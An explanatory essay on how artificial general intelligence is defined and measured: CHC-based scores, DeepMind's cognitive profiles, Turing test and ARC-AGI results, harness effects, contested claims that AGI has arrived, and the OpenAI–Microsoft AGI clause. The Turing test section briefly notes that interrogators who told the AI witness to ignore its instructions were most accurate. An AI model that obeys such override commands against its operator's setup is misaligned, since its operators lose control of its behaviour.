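The list of what this adult can do is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to decades of mental test results. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If people who remember digits well also remember shapes well, but have average vocabularies, the digit and shape tests probably draw on a shared ability. CHC theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities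 at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory.

Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total. A score of 100% means AGI. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
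| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
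| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The framework describes kinds of tasks rather than setting a fixed exam. Anyone can give a system tasks of these kinds, using the best tests available at the time, and grade the answers. This makes it harder for developers to train a model specifically for the exam, but two graders may arrive at different totals. The framework allows for this and leaves readers to judge whether a grader has been reasonable.

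GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories. It could work with a long document during a conversation, but it retained nothing from it afterwards. Developers work around such weaknesses with what the authors call "capability contortions". They can paste an entire codebase into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, so that it doesn't need to remember the code. They can also let it search the web to make up for its unreliable recall. The authors think that these tricks hide the weaknesses, and that relying on the context window will fail for work that needs weeks of accumulated experience.

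These scores are now old, so the 57% illustrates how the measure works but is weak evidence about current systems. In August 2026 the official page of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its model scores from the 2025 table. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would score above 57% with a good harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%.

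### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

GPT-5 scores 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of 10 in the ten domains. Its total of 57 is the ordinary average of those scores as percentages. This average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so a gain of ten percentage points in vision cancels a loss of ten in reasoning.

A geometric mean is stricter. It multiplies the ten percentages together and takes the tenth root, so a single 0 makes the result 0. By this rule, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 had made any progress towards AGI. The rule is also oddly sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage instead of 0, its geometric mean would have jumped from 0 to about 39%, while its ordinary average would barely have moved.

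The weights matter less. If working memory and long-term storage, where GPT-5 is weak, each counted for 20% and the other eight domains shared the rest equally, its total would fall to 48%. Leaving out hearing and speed would raise it to 60%.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say they chose equal weights to prioritize breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. But they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is an argument against adding up the scores at all.

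Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, follows that argument through. The measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. For ten domain scores s₁ to s₁₀, the average is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls further, M(p) approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati averages M(p) over the range from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%. A system with full marks in nine domains and 0 in the tenth would have an ordinary average of 90%, but by this method it scores only a little over a third.

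Fourati uses a total of 58% for GPT-5, not 57%, and reports a geometric mean of 16%, although the true value is 0. The mean comes out at 16% because the calculation replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth. A floor of one billionth would roughly halve the mean with no change in GPT-5. The combined score depends less on the floor, since leaving the zero unchanged would still give about 22%. However, it does depend on the range of p, and averaging from 0 to 1 would have given GPT-5 more than 40%.

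In support of the 24%, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 solved 10% to 18% of ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's puzzles. That range is much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because a model's score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, so the figures could easily be close by chance.

Both ways of averaging also treat every domain as equally essential, but human cases suggest otherwise. A deaf mathematician would score 0 on auditory processing, which would bring a geometric mean down to 0, but nobody concludes that deaf people lack general intelligence. The patient H.M. lost nearly all ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on an IQ test, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Losing memory storage seems to damage general competence far more than losing hearing does, and neither formula can reflect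 this unless someone first chooses the weights.

A system with 100% in every domain scores 100% whatever the value of p, so the dispute over averages is about how far away AGI is, not what counts as reaching it. The dispute affects the claim in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) that AI was already "halfway to AGI". Khoja, a co-author of the definition, also gave a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028. A system could score 95% with full marks in nine domains and half marks in memory storage.

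### Profiles in place of a score

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that gives no total score. It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Reading and mathematics, which make up a fifth of the 2025 score, are not separate faculties here. Speed is not one either, because it depends partly on hardware.

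An evaluator first gives the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks are kept private so that developers cannot train the system on them, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile shows the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier proposals for lacking robust human comparisons. The score tables in *A Definition of AGI*, for example, list two models and no people.

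A system that beats the median person on all ten faculties in the profile would be a better all-rounder than most of the people in the sample. Burnell and colleagues describe it as matching at least half of the sample, which is easy to misread as average ability overall. The description is true of each faculty separately, but few people could beat the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent of one another, only 1 person in 1,024 would do so. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 1 in 11.

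The 2026 paper illustrates its profiles with three imaginary systems, because good tests did not yet exist for many of the faculties on its list. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing.

Burnell and colleagues also list reasons to distrust the results even once the tests exist. A task may not isolate the faculty it is supposed to measure, which is a problem of construct validity, and the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task. A harder problem is how to treat the harness, the software and tools around the model. They recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work together and a model without its tools would not behave as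 it does in use. But under this approach, giving the same model a better harness counts as making it more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events measures how well it searches. The harness can also change scores substantially. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one set of interactive puzzles with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

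The two frameworks could therefore lead to different judgments of a system that writes notes to a file and looks them up the next day. Hendrycks and his co-authors would probably regard the file as another contortion, while Burnell's group would count it as part of the system. People keep diaries too, but a diary does not cure amnesia, so much depends on how well the system can use its notes.

### Which people, with which tools?

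The three frameworks compare AI with different people. *Levels of AGI* uses adults who have the relevant skill, and Burnell's group uses a broad sample of people. In *A Definition of AGI*, a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. A university degree requires less than that, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of AGI. The paper's examples are in English and include a question about the president of the United States, and the authors acknowledge that the examples are not culturally neutral.

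Todd prefers skilled people as the standard, because employers do not fill most jobs with people chosen at random. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to trust a system with a tax return. A broad sample of people is better for testing whether a system has the mental abilities people ordinarily have, since most adults can plan a journey or notice that a friend is upset without training.

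A reader of Todd's essay objected to both standards, arguing that human ability varies by orders of magnitude with the tools and time available. The reader's example was a mathematician, who is far more capable with a pencil than without one, and more capable still with mathematical software. Burnell's rule that people and machines should have the same tools makes the comparison fair, but the evaluator still has to choose which tools to allow and how much time to give. A system that outperforms people when both have an hour may well do worse than they do when both have a month.

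### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Psychologists ask people to repeat seven digits backwards because people who do well on this test also tend to do well on other tasks that involve holding information in mind. A machine might pass the test without being able to do those other tasks, or fail it and still be able to do them.

*A Definition of AGI*, for example, gives GPT-4 no marks for recognising letters, which includes filling in the missing letter in "do_r", but full marks for writing. A person who could not recognise letters could hardly write a good essay. GPT-4 can, because it processes text in chunks that are often several letters long and has only indirect information about how each chunk is spelled. The missing-letter question, which tests literacy in a person, therefore tests something closer to text encoding in GPT-4.

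Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object more broadly, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that people who infer general intelligence from test scores confuse it with an increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks and others, and the essay cites that paper in support because it too calls for dependable performance beyond familiar benchmarks. *A Definition of AGI* advises evaluators to rephrase questions and try similar but different ones, and it usually treats success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient.

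These precautions deal with memorised answers. If the critics mean that systems fail when a task becomes unfamiliar, evaluators can test whether they do. If the critics would still object to a system that passed every variation anyone could invent, their complaint is about how the system works inside, and no test of abilities could answer it. *Levels of AGI* deliberately excludes how a system works and considers only what it can do.

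CHC theory raises a more technical problem because it describes which abilities go together in people. Krakauer's own analysis found a strong general factor in language models. Krakauer also cites a much larger study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which one factor explained about 66% of the variation across 591 models. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor "achievement" instead of intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems.

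The groupings within that general factor may also differ from the human ones. In Krakauer's data, the second-strongest pattern grouped school arithmetic problems with coding, and harder mathematics with advanced science questions, whereas CHC theory would put both kinds of mathematics in the same domain. This pattern explained only about 7% of the variation, so it only weakly suggests that "mathematical ability" may not be one ability in a machine.

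A defender of the 2025 definition could say that it uses CHC theory only as a checklist, just as a surveyor can check a house's plumbing and wiring without believing that one predicts the other. This is a good defence as long as the evaluator tests every ability directly and thoroughly, because the result then doesn't depend on correlations between abilities.

But the checklist came from factor analysis, which detects only abilities on which people differ. It would miss anything that every healthy adult does equally well, because that would produce no correlations. Some of the abilities that machines lack could be of this kind, so ordinary in people that nobody thought to test them. Todd similarly guesses that a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to turn into a test. Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human cognition may not matter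 in machines, and that machines will develop abilities their list doesn't cover. They also say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, rather than as systems with particular mental faculties. This is also a human measure, because people do the work and decide what to pay for it. Todd interprets the definition to mean that an employer would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job.

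Morris and colleagues like that this definition doesn't depend on how a system works and that economic value gives researchers something to measure. But some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and a law or a wary public can prevent a capable system from being used. They therefore prefer to judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

Making money is also a poor sign of generality. *A Definition of AGI* points out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. This example counts against the reported view of OpenAI and Microsoft that AGI is AI able to earn $100 billion in profit. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

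Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard economic definitions as a weakening of the original idea, while *Levels of AGI* places OpenAI's threshold at about the Exceptional level, two steps above Competent. Both can be right. Outperforming people at their own jobs takes great skill, but the charter's plural "systems" could be a thousand narrow programs, each able to do only one job. In 1800 most people worked on the land, so a fleet of self-driving tractors and harvesters would have outperformed them at much of the valuable work of the time.

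Because the charter does not fix which year's work counts, a system can also stop being an AGI when the economy changes. Suppose that 60% of wages pay for office work and 40% for nursing, and that a new system beats people at all the office work but cannot nurse. If "most" means most wages, the system is an AGI. Firms adopt it, office work becomes cheap, and people spend the savings on better nursing. Ten years later, office work accounts for only 15% of the value of all work, so the system is no longer an AGI, even though its abilities haven't changed.

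What people can do also changes as their tools improve. An accountant in 2018, the year of the charter, worked with spreadsheets, while one in 2026 may have an AI assistant that does half the job. A new system then has to outperform the accountant and the assistant together, so each generation of AI can raise the standard that the next must meet.

OpenAI could stop its definition from drifting by fixing a date, for example by counting only the work that people did in 2018 with the tools they had then. But as old jobs disappeared, meeting it would be weaker evidence that a system could do the new ones. Requiring the system to learn new jobs as quickly as people do would solve that problem, but the definition would then be mainly about learning, like Chollet's.

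## Do today's systems already meet the definitions?

AI systems have now passed several tests that people once proposed as marks of general intelligence. In the oldest, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing expected this to test a wide range of abilities, because the interrogator could ask about chess, arithmetic or nearly anything else.

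### The Turing test

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first ran an easier version of the Turing test, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, while people passed in 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the pass rates were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

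Jones and Bergen (2025) then ran Turing's own version of the test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruiting 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then decided which was human. Over 1,023 games, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time.

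Both models were told to play a laid-back, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who usually replied in fewer than five words and did not know much about the world. Without the character, the rate at which GPT-4.5 was judged human fell to 36%. A difference in intelligence can hardly explain the drop, since the model was the same. GPT-4o, a capable model that played no character, was judged human 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23%. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

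Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who judged a witness human because it *lacked* knowledge tended to be right. These results support Jones and Bergen's conclusion that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems. GPT-4.5 still did something difficult, since it had to seem more human than an actual human. But the interrogators were not experts and had little time. The few who said strange things or told the witness to ignore its instructions were the most accurate.

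### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns, and they have had three versions. In the first, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns one grid of each pair into the other, for example by filling in every closed shape, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds. The second version combines several rules in one puzzle, and people take about 300 seconds. The third consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

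| Version | Released | Early AI score | GPT-6.2 in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (winner of the 2020 competition) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% (leading models at launch) | 100% or 70.3%, depending on the harness |

The first version of the test lasted about five years. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, making language models bigger hardly helped, and the breakthrough came when developers trained models to reason before answering. The second version lasted just over a year. ARC Prize's *Results* list a score of 89.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The third version lasted just over five months.

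ARC Prize suspects that practice explains part of the progress on the first two versions. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then check the answers and train on the correct ones, until hardly any puzzle is unfamiliar. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the codes that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This is good evidence that Gemini was trained on such puzzles, but it doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

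For the third version, ARC Prize counts how many moves a player needs in a new game. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the reference for each game was the second-best of ten first-time human players. ARC Prize divided the reference player's move count on a level by the AI's and squared the result, so an AI that needed 100 moves where the person needed 10 scored 1%. ARC Prize (2026) advertised that "Humans score 100%", which is misleading because a player who needs 14 moves where the reference player needed 10 scores only 51%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

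### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, using two harnesses that handled its memory differently. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which OpenAI had complained about in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, when the record of the game grew too long, dropped the oldest part, so the model kept only recent moves and brief notes. The 99.9% came from a harness with OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the reasoning and summarise older material instead of deleting it.

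The standard harness is a bit like correspondence chess in which a new player takes over at every move, with only the record of the game and the last player's notes. A strong team would do fairly well, but worse than one strong player who remembered the plan. A score on this harness therefore partly measures how well the model writes notes for the next move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features and its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than at maximum effort without them.

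ARC Prize had a good reason for using a plain harness. A programmer can build the solution to a game into the software around a model, and the score then measures the programmer's skill. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But OpenAI's features contain nothing about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. They also don't produce a high score by themselves, since they raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

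The 99.9% figure is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. With OpenAI's features, Astra also used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The standard harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions, and the choice of harness can change which model wins. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% with its developer's features, but that Claude Fable 5.2 led 81.2% to 70.3% on the standard harness.

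ARC Prize did not conclude from either figure that Astra was an AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Being able to learn one kind of game is necessary to meet this definition, but not sufficient. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike raising a child or running a shop. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

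### Who says AGI has arrived, and by what standard?

In February 2026, well before Astra, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment that AI already had human-level intelligence. Their standard was broad and reasonably deep cognitive abilities of the kind an individual person has. They thought it unfair to expect a machine to be good at everything, since no person is, or to expect it to make no mistakes or to think as people do. Their evidence included the Turing test results.

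They are right that people have gaps too. Most people cannot do advanced physics, for example. But the gaps in AI systems were often in things that nearly every adult can do. Todd, writing a little later, listed several, including managing a project for more than a couple of days, learning from more than about a week of experience, and coping with someone who is trying to cheat you. The dispute is largely about whether a system can make up for lacking such ordinary abilities by excelling at others. Todd's list is becoming outdated. It included leading models' failure to beat children at Pokémon, but by July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished one of the Pokémon games using only the images on the screen.

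Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has twice said that AGI has arrived. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it had been achieved, a claim that Kahn (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* was contradicted by recent research papers. According to R&D World, his standard was an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app doesn't last. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In September, after Astra's release, he posted "AGI has arrived" without giving a standard. The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that Huang was replying to the head of the firm that built the data centre.

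Earlier in the year, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. He expected AI's abilities to remain uneven, but even the weakest to be good enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. In September he said of Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He gave no definition then, but his earlier one is reasonably clear, and it implies that Astra should be judged by the tasks it does worst.

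The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Information Age quotes two other sceptics. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said the claims had serious flaws when judged by OpenAI's own definitions. Her objection is harder for OpenAI to dismiss, because its charter requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which takes far more than a high score on puzzles.

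### No accepted test

AGI Society responded to Huang and Brockman by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed, and found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Several of those tests had never been tried on Astra. The only evidence on Turing's test, for instance, came from earlier GPT models.

Some of the proposed tests are physical. The coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, but none of the nine got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts they put five dishes in the dishwasher. The software around the model also matters. In a separate experiment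 with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts, and in all ten with better controls. Today's systems still seem some way from passing the coffee test, but that counts against a claim of AGI only if the definition includes physical work.

AGI Society also considered OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It treated the proof as awaiting scrutiny, but a computer has since checked it. Its other reservation, that a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model found the proof, still holds. Astra only helped put the proof into a form a computer could check, so the discovery is not evidence about Astra.

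The comparison includes a list that Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for a bet in December 2024. Brundage bet that AI would manage at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus bet that it would not:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
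4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries, with little or no human help.
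10. Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that it can meet the video game requirement, and its work on Navier–Stokes is one example of converting a proof. The list as a whole is very hard, though. A system that fails at two of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries can still reach eight, but only if it succeeds at the third and at everything else on the list. Hardly any human could do that. Passing would be impressive evidence of general ability, but a system that failed could still be as general as a person.

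### Very easy tasks

Walsh's comparison with an eight-year-old suggests looking for failures on easy tasks. Most eight-year-olds can put a shirt in a washing machine, but today's models can't do the laundry, so Walsh's claim probably holds. Failing at an easy task doesn't show that the models lack general intelligence, though. People have general intelligence, yet optical illusions make them misjudge lengths they could easily check with a ruler.

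Brockman's standard of a high floor covers only tasks that people do on a computer, so being unable to do laundry does not count against a model. But a high floor also requires reliability. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 22% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and it doesn't correct them. An employer might reasonably care more about how often the model completes the whole task correctly than about its accuracy on each step.

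### Have the goalposts moved?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by dropping each test as soon as a machine passes it. The consultancy Forrester makes this charge in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Sceptics sometimes do this, but they can also drop a test because they discover that it never measured what they thought it did. Similarly, a school that drops an exam because pupils could pass by memorising last year's answers is correcting a mistake, not raising its standard because too many pupils passed.

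One way to tell the difference is to check whether anyone made the objection before a machine passed. Critics of the Turing test warned in the 1960s that human judges are easy to fool, and Jones and Bergen acknowledged the test's limitations in 2023, when GPT-4 was still doing worse than people. The later experiment added evidence, since a test on which ELIZA ties with GPT-4o cannot be a good measure of intelligence.

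ARC-AGI-3 is a less clear case. When it launched, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented it as an alarm. Scores then rose from under 1% to 99.9%, but ARC Prize said that AGI had not arrived. The foundation says it had warned from the start that a perfect score would not be proof, and its technical report, published months before Astra, called the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". So it did not break a promise by saying that AGI had not arrived. But it admitted that it had wrongly expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it solved the games, whereas Astra needed about half as many. Anyone who shared that expectation should now think AGI is closer than they previously thought, even if they still think it has not arrived.

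But if the designers replace every test that a machine passes, their tests can never show that AGI *has* arrived, so they need a rule for when to stop. Chollet offered one in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will be here once nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) likewise describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The next version, due in early 2027, will test whether a system can come up with new ideas. ARC Prize will have kept to the rule if ordinary people find that version easy, but it will have raised the standard above the ordinary human level if the tasks require the originality of a good scientist.

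Forrester complains that Marcus helped write the 2025 definition, which is based on a well-educated adult, then shifted the debate to the much harder list from his bet. But Marcus made the bet before the definition was written, and with someone who expected AI to succeed, which counts against the complaint. Still, the two standards are very different, and a system could meet the 2025 definition without writing anything worthy of a Pulitzer. It is consistent for Marcus to use the list to settle his bet, but not to show that a system falls short of the definition he signed.

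People can also lower the standard for AGI. Huang's standard in March was far easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter, because a program could create a billion-dollar app and still be unable to do the app company's accounts.

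## Does it matter if the term stays vague?

Nobody has to act when Jensen Huang says on a podcast that AGI has arrived. But for nearly seven years, OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, that would have ended some of Microsoft's rights when AGI arrived. The companies needed a way to tell whether that had happened, and they tried several.

### The AGI clause

Under a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's 2018 charter had already defined AGI, but lawyers would have struggled to apply a phrase like "most economically valuable work".

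In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition the year before. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is an absurd definition of intelligence, but it is reasonable in a contract, because the investors' returns were capped and they presumably did not want OpenAI to cut them off before they reached the cap. The definition still left room for argument. It required only the *ability* to generate the money, so someone would have had to forecast the profits of a system that might not have earned any yet.

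In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. If the panel agreed, OpenAI could stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030. It would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided. The panel dealt with an obvious conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to save money by declaring AGI. But the announcement did not name the experts or give the definition they would apply. The journalist Alex Heath wrote in Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* that the arrangement looked like "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

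The panel never had to rule. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement did not mention AGI, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this phrase to mean that the clause was gone. Five months later, OpenAI suggested that, with Astra, AGI had arrived or was close. A formal declaration would not have changed what OpenAI owed under the April terms, whereas under the October terms it would have gone to the panel, with the revenue share at stake.

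Commercial pressure, and not just the vagueness of AGI, seems to have led the companies to give up the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might breach their contract. Heath infers that access to other clouds was worth more to OpenAI than the clause, though OpenAI also listed "certainty" among its reasons for the new agreement. The companies ended up choosing a date over a definition, but that does not prove the definition would have failed, because nobody ever tried to apply it.

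Amazon's deal with OpenAI may also have included an AGI condition. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone. According to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*, the milestone was blacked out in the public filings, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not doing "new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". His statement does not rule out a deal in which reaching AGI triggers a payment. Amazon had paid in full by the end of July, although OpenAI had not gone public, and PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) notes that Amazon did not explain why. The contract let Amazon pay early at any time, so the payment is not evidence that OpenAI had reached any milestone.

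### What laws use instead

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the problem by writing laws that don't depend on whether anyone has built AGI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Regulators presume that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. It also requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills or injures more than 50 people.

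"Significant generality" is as vague as most definitions of AGI. Toner, in a 2026 essay on the term, jokes about how similar "general-purpose artificial intelligence" sounds to "artificial general intelligence". But the European phrase only has to separate models like those behind ChatGPT from spam filters, which is easy. The computing threshold then identifies the models that need closer attention. That threshold is exact, but computing power is only a stand-in for ability. When developers find better training methods, a model below the threshold can become more capable than older ones above it. Lawmakers then have to change the threshold or rely on tests of what models can do.

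AGI can still influence legislation that doesn't mention it. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate later removed. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think promises of AGI helped motivate the ban. A politician who expects AGI to cure diseases and fix the climate may vote against regulating AI without asking what AGI means.

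### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

Contracts and laws need a definition of AGI only for a limited purpose. Outside them, the argument over what AGI means may never end if AGI is what W. B. Gallie, in a 1956 paper, called an essentially contested concept. Gallie imagined a sport in which the champion is the team that plays best, with no points to decide it. One team might be known for speed and another for accuracy, and each team's supporters would insist that their team's strength was the one that mattered. More matches would not settle the argument, because the supporters already agree about what happened on the field.

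Gallie gave seven conditions for such a concept:

1. Using it credits something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts differently.
4. New circumstances can change what counts.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word.
6. All sides trace the concept back to an example whose authority they accept.
7. Their competition is likely to sustain or improve on what that example achieved.

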